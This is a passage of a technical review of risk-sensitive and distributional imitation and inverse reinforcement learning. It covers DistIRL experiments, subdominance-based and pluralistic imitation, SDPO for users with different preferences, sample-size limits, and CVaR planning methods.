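The most unusual test compares inferred rewards with brain signals. Wu and colleagues used existing recordings of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. A depth camera had recorded the movements, and software had divided them into short units called syllables, such as grooming or sniffing. The researchers analysed 159 sequences, treating the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action, which gave ten possible states and ten possible actions.

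The recordings also included dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions. Earlier work had shown that a simulated agent could reproduce the mice's transitions between syllables if it used dopamine as its reward. Wu and colleagues tested whether they could do the reverse and infer dopamine from behaviour. They fitted DistIRL to the behaviour alone, then compared the inferred reward distributions with the dopamine measurements.

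Across mice and sequences, the correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine was about 0.3 for the version with skewed rewards, higher than for the version with symmetric rewards, Bayesian IRL or a method that infers a single reward value. The skewed version's distributions were also closer to the dopamine distributions in Wasserstein distance than Bayesian IRL's were.

The correlation is fairly good evidence that behaviour contains some information about dopamine, because the program had no access to the dopamine data. But a correlation of 0.3 is modest. It accounts for about 9% of the variance, so most of the differences in average dopamine remain unexplained.

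The evidence about the shape of the distributions is weaker. Rewards inferred from behaviour have no natural unit, so the Wasserstein distance depends on how researchers scale them and the dopamine signal. Dopamine fluctuations are often skewed to the right, so a skewed family of distributions has an advantage even if the method learns little about individual actions. Shuffling the dopamine distributions between actions would be a useful control. If the fit stayed as good, the method would have captured only the general shape of dopamine signals.

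### Robots with rare penalties

The largest experiments use simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of tasks and recordings for offline learning. Wu and colleagues added random penalties for unsafe movement. At every step on which HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, exceeds a speed limit, it loses 70 units of reward with probability 0.1. With the same probability, the one-legged Hopper loses 50 and the two-legged Walker2d loses 30 when they lean too far.

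They trained experts to maximise CVaR on these tasks and recorded ten episodes from each. The learners then imitated the experts without seeing the rewards. The table shows average returns over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | DistIRL | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | Offline ML-IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,469 ± 59 | 2,828 ± 281 | 1,259 ± 78 | 826 ± 231 | 3,540 ± 44 |
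| Hopper | 886 ± 1 | 346 ± 1 | 260 ± 10 | 192 ± 56 | 892 ± 3 |

On Walker2d, DistIRL scored 1,526 ± 148, a higher average than the expert or any other method in the comparison. However, its lead over the next highest was well within the variation between runs.

With only ten demonstrations, DistIRL came within about 2% of the expert's average on HalfCheetah and Hopper and beat cloning by a large margin. But the comparison favours DistIRL, which used CVaR at 5% and so started with a suitable assumption about the expert's attitude to risk. ValueDICE, an offline method that matches occupancy measures, assumes the expert cares only about expected returns. Offline ML-IRL plans with a learned model of the environment, and Wu and colleagues say its poor result was expected because the model was learned from data that did not fit the new experts' behaviour.

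The table also reports only averages, which show little about the tail. The penalties are random at each step, but the randomness largely averages out over a long episode. A HalfCheetah that exceeded the speed limit for 1,000 steps would lose 7,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only 664. A learner can therefore get a high average return by avoiding the penalised speeds, even if its return distribution differs in shape from the expert's.

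Wu and colleagues compare whole return distributions mainly for HalfCheetah. Over 200 episodes, DistIRL's return distribution followed the expert's closely at all quantiles, while Bayesian IRL's departed from it, especially among the highest returns. DistIRL also had smaller errors in the variance and higher moments. This is the most direct evidence for their main claim. Similar comparisons for Hopper and Walker2d, with CVaR reported for each method, would show whether the result holds for other robots.

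DistIRL's average result on HalfCheetah is also reported inconsistently. The main comparison gives 3,469 ± 59, but two other tables give 3,539.74 ± 44.26 for what appears to be the same setting. The second figure rounds to exactly the expert's result, 3,540 ± 44. The 2% difference would not change the ranking, but it makes it unclear how closely DistIRL matched the expert. Where the two other tables give results for Hopper and Walker2d with ten demonstrations, they agree with the main comparison.

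Fewer demonstrations were often enough. With one episode instead of ten, the average return was 3,238 on HalfCheetah, 749 on Hopper and 1,152 on Walker2d. A learner cannot estimate from one episode how often an expert has bad episodes, so if it does well, it has probably learned from the expert's many individual actions and the supplied risk measure.

With the original, deterministic rewards, DistIRL had the highest average of the offline methods on Hopper (3,411) and Walker2d (4,570). On HalfCheetah, it scored 7,779, while Offline ML-IRL scored 11,231 using additional data. DistIRL reached 11,239 when given the same amount of data.

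### Which part of the method matters

Wu and colleagues tested six versions of the method to separate the effects of the reward model, the critic and the loss. They used HalfCheetah with right-skewed random rewards and a risk-averse expert, and rescaled performance so that the worst version scored 0 and the best 1.

| Reward model | Critic | Dominance loss | Mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Quantiles | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.02 |
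| Distribution | Mean only | 0.67 ± 0.31 | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Single value | Quantiles | – | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Single value | Mean only | – | 0.22 ± 0.00 |

Replacing mean matching with the dominance loss helped with both critics, especially the quantile critic. Under mean matching, versions with the more detailed quantile critic did worse than those with a critic that estimated only the mean.

This is good evidence that the dominance loss contributes to performance on this task, despite the weaknesses of the written objective. It does not show that dominance is the best distributional loss, because none of the versions used the Wasserstein distance, which would penalise shortfall as well as excess. The rescaling also hides the size of the differences in actual returns.

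### Choosing the wrong risk measure

DistIRL infers rewards, but the engineer has to supply the expert's attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters by training HalfCheetah learners with different risk measures on demonstrations from the same risk-averse expert. One of these measures, Wang's transform, has a setting between −1 and 1. Positive values give more weight to bad outcomes, negative values to good ones, and zero gives the mean.

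| Risk measure | Attitude | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 5% | Strongly risk-averse | 3,540 ± 44 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | Risk-averse | 3,384 ± 151 |
| CVaR, worst 90% | Nearly neutral | 2,851 ± 690 |
| Wang, 0.9 | Strongly risk-averse | 3,439 ± 314 |
| Wang, 0.5 | Risk-averse | 2,850 ± 1,221 |
| Wang, 0.05 | Nearly neutral | 2,670 ± 731 |
| Wang, −0.5 | Risk-seeking | 1,755 ± 13 |
| Wang, −0.9 | Strongly risk-seeking | 445 ± 2 |

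Risk-averse measures gave the best results, but not all of them did well. Wang's transform at 0.5 averaged only 2,850, with large differences between runs. Behavioural cloning, which needs no assumption about risk, scored about the same in the main comparison (2,828). Nearly neutral measures gave similar averages, and with a strongly risk-seeking measure DistIRL lost 87% of the return. Much of DistIRL's advantage over cloning on this task therefore depends on knowing in advance that the expert is cautious and choosing a risk measure to match.

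An engineer who doesn't know the true reward cannot use these scores to choose a risk measure. She could instead test how well each measure predicts held-out demonstrations. But as in the two-goal example, a wrong variance can offset a wrong attitude to risk, so several combinations of the two may predict the same behaviour equally well. These combinations could still lead to different actions in a new environment.

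Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, describe identifying risk measures from behaviour as largely unresolved, and note that it is harder when the costs are also unknown. They ask the expert to act in a series of environments whose probabilities they control, and assume that her true cost function and risk measure appear together on a finite list of candidates. Under some technical conditions, any two candidates lead to different choices in at least one environment, and enough randomly designed environments identify the right candidate. In simulations, choosing the environments deliberately was much faster than designing them at random.

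An experimenter could first offer the mouse places that give known amounts of reward with known probabilities, and use its choices to learn how it responds to risk. Its visits to the noisy place would then be better evidence of how variable it finds the reward there. DistIRL works from a fixed set of recordings, so it cannot run the extra tests that would separate the mouse's caution from variability in the reward.

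## Stochastic dominance when demonstrators or users want different things

DistIRL assumes that all the demonstrations come from an expert with a single attitude to risk, but many datasets combine recordings from people with different aims. Suppose two drivers have to get past an obstacle, ideally quickly and with few bumps. One is in a hurry and goes left, which takes 4 minutes and has 8 bumps. The other is carrying something fragile and goes right, which takes 8 minutes and has 4 bumps. Neither driver uses the third route, which takes 5 minutes and has 5 bumps.

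### What averaging does to two routes

Copying both drivers at once can be worse than copying either. Suppose steering is recorded as a number, with −1 for the left route and +1 for the right, and the car hits the obstacle at any value between −0.5 and 0.5. If the learner's steering follows a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.2, cloning centres the distribution on the average of the demonstrations, which is 0, and the learner crashes 99% of the time.

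Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, trace this failure to the loss. Cloning gives a learner an infinite penalty for never doing something the expert does, but no explicit penalty for doing things the expert never would. They instead use the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises behaviour the expert would not show. The learner then settles on one route. They argue that one route is enough in many tasks, which is reasonable if the drivers have no real preference. Here, though, a learner that always goes left breaks the second driver's cargo.

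A more flexible policy can clone both routes by going left half the time and right half the time, but matching an average does not require this. If the engineer's cost is minutes plus bumps, both routes cost 12, so a learner that always goes left matches the demonstrations' average cost exactly. A learner trained to minimise this cost would choose the third route, which costs 10. The third route is a good compromise if the first driver can spare a minute and the second can accept another bump. If the first driver has to arrive within 4 minutes and the second's cargo breaks at the fifth bump, it fails both drivers every time.

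Cloning can also do badly on the averages themselves. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) study experts who each make an efficient trade-off, meaning that no policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They prove that cloning the pooled demonstrations can produce a policy that some other policy beats on every objective, by at least a third of the largest possible return. More data does not help. In the example of the three routes, a learner that takes each demonstrated route half the time averages 6 minutes and 6 bumps, while the third route takes 5 minutes and has 5 bumps. In longer tasks, the learner can also switch styles, driving fast in some states and cautiously in others.

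### Beating each demonstration

*Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compares the learner with individual demonstrations, whereas Ziebart's earlier maximum entropy method matches average feature counts. The goal is a learner that beats every demonstration on every cost feature. As in Syed and colleagues' method, the engineer lists the features and knows that less of each is better, but does not know the weights. A trajectory that is at least as good as a demonstration on every feature has no higher total cost under any non-negative weights, so this holds even if the weights differ from one demonstrator to the next.

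Such a trajectory may not exist, so they minimise a penalty for falling short, which they call subdominance. If fₖ is the total of feature k along a trajectory, then

subdominance = the sum over features k of max(αₖ · (fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration)) + 1, 0)

The slope αₖ sets how sharply the penalty rises. To avoid any penalty on feature k, the learner must beat the demonstration by at least 1/αₖ. Suppose both slopes are 1, the learner goes left and the demonstration goes right. The time penalty is max(4 − 8 + 1, 0) = 0, because the learner is 4 minutes faster. The bump penalty is max(8 − 4 + 1, 0) = 5. The subdominance is therefore 5, and the learner's lead on time does not reduce it.

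Without the margin, the penalty would be 4. Ziebart and colleagues prove that this penalty is the largest amount by which the learner's cost can exceed the demonstration's when each feature's weight can be anything from 0 to its slope. The shortfall is a similar worst case over utility functions.

Their program learns a set of cost weights. In each round it computes the lowest-cost trajectory under the current weights, finds the demonstrations that this trajectory fails to beat by the margin, and raises the weights on the features where it falls short. Clumsy demonstrations are easy to beat, so they soon stop affecting the result. The remaining ones are called support vectors, and their share of the demonstrations gives a guarantee. If 20 of 100 are support vectors, the learner should on average beat at least 80% of new demonstrations from the same population on every feature.

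The experiment used recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target. On unseen tasks, the learned trajectory beat 78% of the demonstrations on all the features, compared with 50% for maximum entropy IRL. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the maximum entropy IRL figure to 72% at best. The people differed mostly in how well they pointed, since all were trying to reach the same target quickly. The result is therefore good evidence that the method copes with uneven skill, but not much evidence about how it handles conflicting aims.

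### Training a policy to be acceptable

The 2022 method computes an optimal trajectory in every round, which is impractical for many tasks. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) removes this step by training a classifier directly on subdominance, aiming to beat a set of reference decisions on both accuracy and fairness between groups. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) does the same for policies that act over many steps.

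"Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. On this view, a demonstration shows what the demonstrator found acceptable. If a learner's trajectory has zero subdominance against it, the demonstrator should accept that trajectory too, provided that her standard depends only on the listed features and that she never prefers a higher value of any cost feature. The program runs the current policy, computes its subdominance against the demonstrations and uses reinforcement learning to reduce it. It can also compare short segments, so that it can use a good segment from a poor demonstration.

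Shah and colleagues measured how often a learner's trajectory was at least as good as a held-out demonstration on every feature. They divided this rate by how often one demonstration met the same standard against another, so a score above 1 means the learner is acceptable more often than a randomly chosen demonstrator. The table compares the version trained on whole trajectories with two older methods.

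| Task | Cloning | GAIL | Focused satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.19 | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Lunar lander | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Hopper | 0.00 | 6.40 | 1.63 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 3.99 | 1.93 |
| Walker | 8.73 | 0.00 | 1.44 |

Focused satisficing was the only one of the three methods to score above 1 on every task, although another method scored higher on three of the five. The ratios don't show the absolute rates. If demonstrations rarely beat one another on every feature, most demonstrators may have grounds to object even when the ratio is high.

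This version also earned a higher average return than the demonstrations on all five tasks. When people demonstrated lunar lander with a game controller, it averaged 193, compared with 173 for the demonstrators and −75 for cloning, the best of the older methods. The other versions of focused satisficing averaged between −487 and 6 on these human demonstrations.

A high acceptability score does not always come with a high return. With computer-generated demonstrations, a version that learned its own features had the highest acceptability score on the lunar lander (2.24) but an average return of −269. GAIL scored 0 but had an average return of 256. As with feature matching, the listed features have to cover what matters. Each computer-generated dataset came from a single mediocre policy, so those demonstrations varied more in quality than in aim.

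### Pairing trajectories

Subdominance compares the learner with every demonstration, including those by people with other aims, which can push the learner towards a compromise. The table shows the penalty for three learners, with both slopes at 1 and no margin. One column averages the penalty over all pairs of a learner trajectory and a demonstration. The other uses optimal transport, the method used earlier for sorted returns, to pair each learner trajectory with a different demonstration.

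| Learner | Average minutes | Average bumps | All combinations | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Always the third route | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Left or right, 50% each | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Comparing all combinations favours the third route. The learner that takes both demonstrated routes gets a penalty of 4 whenever its left-hand trip is compared with a right-hand demonstration, or the reverse. Pairing removes this penalty because it matches each left-hand trip with a left-hand demonstration.

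Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* that matching or exceeding the demonstrators' expected performance does not produce a learner that supports qualitatively distinct demonstrations. They propose an imitation objective, pluralistic stochastic dominance, in which the learner aims to dominate the demonstrations' reward distribution across a range of reward functions. They use optimal transport to match the learner's trajectories with demonstrations, and report theoretical and practical benefits.

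The routes show why a range of rewards matters. Half the demonstrations take 4 minutes, so if only time counts, a learner that dominates them must take the left route, the only one that fast, on at least half its trips. If only bumps count, the same reasoning requires the right-hand route on at least half its trips. The only learner that meets both conditions splits its trips equally between left and right. If only the sum of minutes and bumps counted, the third route would dominate, and the learner could drop both demonstrated styles.

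A learner that keeps both styles may still give a person the wrong one. If it picks a route at random, the hurried driver still gets the slow route on half of her trips. To give her the fast route consistently, the learner needs information about who she is or what she wants.

### Moving probability only where users agree

The same conflict arises when people judge a system's output instead of demonstrating a task. Training on human feedback usually assumes that all raters share one reward function and treats their disagreements as noise, so a majority's preferences can override a minority's. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (SDPO), Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) look for a policy that is at least as good as the initial one for every user, using only each user's ranking of a set of sample outputs.

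A ranking shows that a user prefers output A to output B, but not by how much. A new policy dominates the initial one for that user if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function that fits the ranking. This applies the earlier theorem about utility functions to ranks instead of amounts. So if every user ranks A at least as high as B, moving probability from B to A preserves dominance for all of them.

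Suppose there are four outputs, each with probability 25%. One user ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Both prefer A and B to C and D, so the program can move all the probability from C and D to A or B. It cannot move any between A and B, because one user would object to either move. The program goes through the users in a random order and gives each user's favourite the probability of every output that all users rank below it. If the first user goes first, A ends with 75% and B with 25%. If the second user does, the shares are reversed. The program repeats this over many random orders and uses REINFORCE to train the policy towards the resulting probabilities.

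Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Both users prefer short paths, but one wants to avoid certain grey regions and the other does not care about them. The initial policy was cloned from demonstrations that reflected both preferences. They compared SDPO with a method that trains on a weighted combination of the users' true rewards, which would normally be unknown, and with self-play preference optimisation, which learns from the users' choices between pairs of trajectories.

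| | Combined true rewards | Self-play | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change for user 1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Change for user 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
| Change in the equal mixture | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Dominance, user 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dominance, user 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Pairwise wins, user 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Pairwise wins, user 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

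The first three rows give changes in average reward, measured in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. The mixture has its own, probably smaller, standard deviation, so its change is not the average of the two above it. SDPO was the only method that improved the result for both users. Self-play improved the mixture more than SDPO did, 1.772 against 1.090, but left user 2 worse off. User 2 is probably the one who wants to avoid the grey regions, since the self-play policy seldom avoided them. Training on the combined rewards produced only one style of path, while SDPO produced both styles and a range of trade-offs between them.

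The dominance rows give the share of 100 new trajectories that can be matched one-to-one with initial trajectories the user likes less. A score near 100% can go with a modest share of wins in random pairings, because dominance compares outcomes of the same rank. Even an exact copy of the initial policy would score about 90% on average, so the changes in reward are better evidence that SDPO improved the policy. The experiment demonstrates the principle on one simple task with two users, and the results have no error bars. It does not show how well the method would work for a language model with thousands of users.

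### The price of improving things for everyone

Compared with self-play, SDPO gave user 1 about a third of the gain, and the gain on the mixture was about 40% smaller. Someone who wants only the largest total benefit would choose self-play. The case for SDPO is stronger when nobody can compensate the losers, or when the same people would lose every time.

The sacrifice grows as people disagree more. Farajzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with examples in which two users rank eight outputs. In their example of moderate agreement, the users agree on the order of 17 of the 28 pairs, and for each of five outputs there is another that both users prefer. If all outputs start with equal probability, 62.5% of the probability can move to outputs both users prefer. In their example of low agreement, the users agree on only 3 pairs, and the share that can move falls to 37.5%. It falls to zero when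 the rankings are exactly opposite.

More users make unanimous agreement rarer. If ten people ranked outputs independently and at random, they would all agree on only one pair in 512. Real preferences overlap far more than that, but one contrarian or careless ranker can still block a change that everyone else wants. Similarly, the set of policies that beat every demonstration shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and can become empty, as Ziebart and colleagues point out in slides on subdominance.

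Requiring dominance can even block a change that benefits both people on average. Suppose the initial policy goes left or right with equal probability, and the users are the two drivers. Switching to the third route would reduce the hurried driver's average time from 6 minutes to 5 and the careful driver's average number of bumps from 6 to 5. SDPO cannot make this switch because the drivers disagree about every pair of routes: the hurried driver ranks them left, third, right, and the careful driver ranks them in the opposite order. Their rankings don't show whether, for example, the hurried driver finds 5 minutes nearly as good as 4 or as useless as 8. SDPO protects a driver who finds the third route useless, but it also rules out that route when it would be a good compromise. Asking the drivers how much they would mind an extra minute or bump could determine which is the case.

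The rule can also preserve a bias in the initial policy, because it requires improvement for everyone. If that policy always goes left, the careful driver gets 8 bumps on every trip, but any other route would make the hurried driver worse off. The choice of initial policy therefore matters as much as the training rule.

Other methods represent disagreement without giving each person a veto. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a set of reward functions instead of one. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, about 70% of the reward functions should score it higher. This preserves minority views, but an engineer still has to decide how a single policy should act on them.

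Most of the conflict disappears if users do not have to share a policy. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues train a separate policy for each expert but share demonstrations wherever the experts' recorded choices agree. The two drivers could share data on ordinary roads and keep their own data for the obstacle. As the data grows, each policy approaches its own expert's trade-off, and the hurried driver's preferences no longer limit the careful driver's policy. This approach requires knowing which driver made each recording, and it does not help when one policy has to serve both, as when they ride in the same car.

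## What distributional criteria cost in data and planning

Each demonstration supplies only one return, however many steps it contains. The sample size for estimating the expert's return distribution is therefore the number of demonstrations, whereas behavioural cloning gets a training example from every step.

### How much the demonstrations reveal

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, used earlier for RS-KT, limits how far the cumulative curve of n independent demonstrations can lie from the true one at any return. At 95% confidence,

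margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)), or about 1.36/√n

The table compares this margin with the chance that the demonstrations contain no example of a rare event.

| Demonstrations | Margin | Miss a 5% event | Miss a 1% event | Miss a 0.1% event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | Almost never | 0.004% | 37% |

If three of ten demonstrations have a return below 50, the true probability of such a return could be anything from 0 to 73%. It takes 299 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once, and 2,995 for a 0.1% event.

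By the same worst-case standard, learning the average return requires no fewer samples than learning the whole distribution. If returns lie in a range of length H, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between the sample average and the true average by H times the margin. The DKW inequality gives the same bound on the Wasserstein distance between the sample distribution and the true distribution.

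Estimating the tail takes more data than estimating the mean. For the average of the worst 5% of returns, the earlier CVaR bound multiplies a Wasserstein error by 20, so 1,000 demonstrations guarantee that average only to within 86% of the range. The error is smaller for most distributions. If returns are normally distributed and the sample is large, estimating the average of the worst 5% takes about six times as many episodes as estimating the mean equally well.

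### Training on the worst episodes

The same scarcity slows training. Lacotte and colleagues reweight episodes for CVaR, so at α = 5%, five episodes in a batch of 100 get a weight of 20 each and the other 95 contribute nothing.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems with training on this average by gradient steps. The program ignores its best episodes, so early in training it may discard those in which it found a good action. The gradient can also vanish, because each of the worst episodes moves the policy in proportion to the gap between its return and the α quantile. If the worst episodes all have the same return, every gap is zero and the policy stops changing.

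Their remedy keeps every episode but replaces its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. Successful episodes then count as C, so training still favours them over failures. If C equals the α quantile of the best policy's returns, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. This follows from the earlier formula for CVaR as a maximum over thresholds, because min(R, C) = C − max(C − R, 0).

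Mead and colleagues tested the method in a maze where the short route passes a guard post and the safe route is much longer. The guard is there 20% of the time and imposes a penalty of 32 on average. All six runs with capped returns learned the safe route. Mead and colleagues also adapted PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to train on only the worst 5% of episodes. Two of the six PPO runs learned the safe route, one learned the short route, and three never reached the goal. The standard CVaR method never reached the goal.

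The right cap is unknown, so the program estimates it during training and never lets the estimate fall below a chosen minimum. The choice of minimum mattered a great deal in the mazes. When it was set to the theoretically correct value, the program settled on the short route before it had found the safe one.

Mead and colleagues show that the CVaR of any policy is a valid minimum. An engineer who knows the reward could therefore set the minimum to the expert's CVaR, although ten demonstrations would give only a rough estimate of it.

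### Why total variation can cost exponentially more

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of demonstrations needed to match the expert's return distribution in total variation can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

In the example with the decimal reward, the environment draws a state at random at each step after the first, and the expert's final action depends on the whole sequence. With two possible states and 20 draws, there are about a million equally likely sequences. After a million demonstrations, any particular sequence still has about a 37% chance of not having appeared. For a missing sequence, the learner can only guess between two final actions, so it puts half of its probability on the wrong one. The expected total variation between the two trajectory distributions is then at least 0.37 × 1/2, or about 0.18. Adding one more draw doubles the number of demonstrations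 needed.

Each trajectory has a different return, so the same error appears in the return distribution. But a wrong final action changes the return by less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which barely affects the Wasserstein distance.

The events that matter to an engineer usually have the form "the return is below z", and the DKW inequality bounds the error in their estimated probabilities for all z at once. Engineers rarely need to match the probabilities of other events, such as a distant decimal digit of the return being 1.

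### Which criteria split into steps

Estimating the expert's return distribution is only half the task, because the learner still needs a policy that produces it. For expected returns, planners use the Bellman equation. Without discounting, it is

Q(s, a) = expected reward now + the average, over next states s′, of the highest Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the highest expected total reward from taking action a in state s. The planner starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the best action in each state. It can ignore past rewards because they add the same amount to every action's total.

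*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies two conditions that a criterion must meet for this method to work. If option A is better than option B, then adding the same sum to both must not make B better than A, and neither must mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion.

The expert who gambles for €150 only after earning €1,000 violates the first condition, because adding €1,000 to both options reverses her choice. CVaR satisfies the first condition but violates the second. Marthe and colleagues prove that, among criteria that change continuously with the return distribution, only the mean and exponential utilities satisfy both. They assume a fixed number of steps and no discounting. With discounting, the exponential utilities fail too, unless the planner adjusts the utility function from step to step.

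Distributional reinforcement learning stores the whole distribution of future returns for every action, but Marthe and colleagues show that this does not remove the restriction. The stored distribution covers only future returns, so the planner still cannot account for past rewards or for what would have happened on other branches.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. A planner can compute the variance of a fixed policy's return by working backwards with two numbers per state, the mean and mean square of the remaining return. For CVaR it has to approximate the distribution, for example by storing N quantiles. The error in Wasserstein distance is then at most H²/(2N) for H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so 5,000 quantiles are enough to keep it to at most 1 over 100 steps. In a test with 70 steps, the bound was about twice the actual error.

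### Risk of the whole return and risk at each step

Suppose a courier earns 1 for delivering a parcel, and her first attempt fails 10% of the time. If it fails, she can either give up and take a certain 0.1 or try again, with a 10% chance of failing and earning nothing. She wants to maximize her average earnings over her worst 5% of days.

If she plans to try again, she earns 0 on 1% of days and 1 on the rest, so the average over her worst 5% of days is (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 0.8. If she plans to give up, she earns 0.1 on 10% of days, so the average over her worst 5% is 0.1, and she should plan to try again.

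Now suppose the first attempt has failed and she applies the same rule to what remains. Trying again gives 0 in the worst 5% of cases, while giving up gives 0.1, so she abandons her plan. This time inconsistency arises because the worst 5% of all days make up half of the days on which the first attempt fails. After a failure she should therefore look at the worst 50% of cases, where trying again still averages 0.8.

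Nested risk avoids the inconsistency by applying the risk measure again at every step. The planner scores each state by the CVaR of the next reward plus the next state's score. It plans from the start to give up after a failure, and it follows that plan when a failure occurs. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) introduced risk measures of this kind and derived Bellman-style equations for them.

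A nested score is hard to interpret. If the courier's contract forces her to try again after a failed first attempt, the second attempt scores 0. The first attempt has a 10% chance of leading to that score, so the whole job also scores 0. She would therefore choose a guaranteed 0.1 over the job, even though her worst 5% of days would average 0.8.

A nested risk measure can also be too optimistic. Suppose a courier has bad weather on 10% of days, when the only job pays a guaranteed 0.7. On other days, a job pays 1 but fails 1% of the time and then pays nothing. The CVaR at 5% is 0.8 for an ordinary day and 0.7 for a bad-weather day, so the nested CVaR at 5% is 0.7. But over all days, the courier earns 0 on 0.9% of them, and the worst 5% average 0.57.

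A common way to use distributional reinforcement learning is to store the distribution of the remaining return for each action and pick the action with the highest CVaR. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that this method optimises neither kind of risk.

| Decision | Whole-return CVaR | Nested CVaR | Usual distributional method |
|---|---|---|---|
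| After a failure: try again or take 0.1 | Try again | Take 0.1 | Take 0.1 |
| Before starting: accept a job with a compulsory second attempt, or take 0.1 | Accept | Take 0.1 | Accept |

After a failure, the program evaluates the second attempt by the worst 5% of that attempt's outcomes alone, as a nested planner does. Before the compulsory job, it combines both attempts into one distribution, which has a CVaR of 0.8. The best policies in these examples need no memory, so a lack of memory does not cause the mistake. DistIRL chooses actions in much the same way, but its convergence proof assumes nested risk.

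### Planning with a running threshold

To optimise the CVaR of the whole return, a planner generally must track past rewards. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that one extra number is enough to summarise them. In terms of returns, the planner fixes a threshold t and looks for the policy with the smallest average shortfall below t. After each step, it subtracts the reward from t and, if rewards are discounted, divides the result by γ. The policy then depends on the current state and the remaining threshold. An outer search finds the best starting threshold.

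For the courier, that threshold is 1. After a failed attempt she still needs the full 1. Trying again would leave her 0.1 short on average, compared with 0.9 for giving up, so she keeps to her plan. Bäuerle and Ott point out that a decision-maker who fixes the threshold instead of the percentage is consistent over time.

Lim and Malik add the running threshold to distributional reinforcement learning. Their guarantees cover only problems in which the best CVaR policy needs no memory, and Lim and Malik do not settle whether training always converges to that policy. Later work extended the running threshold to spectral risk measures, according to *Beyond CVaR* (2025).

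The original method gives the program no feedback until the episode ends. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding each step by the amount it reduces the remaining shortfall. If the threshold is 10 and three steps earn 4 each, the program receives 4, 4 and 2. Without discounting, these are the same rewards that Mead and colleagues obtain by capping returns.

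The program still has to store a value for every combination of state and remaining threshold. Muni and colleagues divide the thresholds into a grid, which introduces an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer, but a single run finds policies for all levels of CVaR. They also recount that researchers used a different recursive formula for CVaR for years before others showed that it does not yield the best policy. Research in newer settings, such as learning from corrupted human feedback, still uses the running threshold (*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, 2026).

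*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines a running total of rewards with stored return distributions. The method can optimise any expected utility when there is no discounting and the number of steps is fixed. One example minimises the average distance between the return and a target. For an expert like the taxi driver, who always earns 1, setting the target to 1 makes this average equal to the Wasserstein distance between the learner's returns and hers.

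Matching an expert whose returns vary is harder. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that planning backwards works only if choosing the best option on every branch also gives the best mixture of branches. Suppose the expert gets 0 or 2 with equal probability. The learner enters one of two rooms at random and can choose a return of 0, 1 or 2 in each. Each constant return is at a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the expert's distribution, so a planner that considers one room at a time cannot rank them. Choosing 0 in one room and 2 in the other matches the expert exactly. RS-KT finds such combinations because its linear program chooses the frequencies on all branches together, which is also why it becomes slow.

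### Checking a finished learner

Training losses are poor evidence of a match because the learner was fitted to them. A better check is to run the finished policy in new episodes, with the same reward and distribution of starting states as the demonstrations, and compare the returns with those of demonstrations kept out of training.

A good first check is a quantile plot, which pairs the expert's and learner's returns by rank and plots the learner's against the expert's. Points on the diagonal indicate a match, and a dip below it at the low end means the learner's bad episodes are worse than the expert's. With 200 episodes, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison on HalfCheetah, the worst 5% consists of ten points, and the DKW margin on each cumulative curve is about 0.1.

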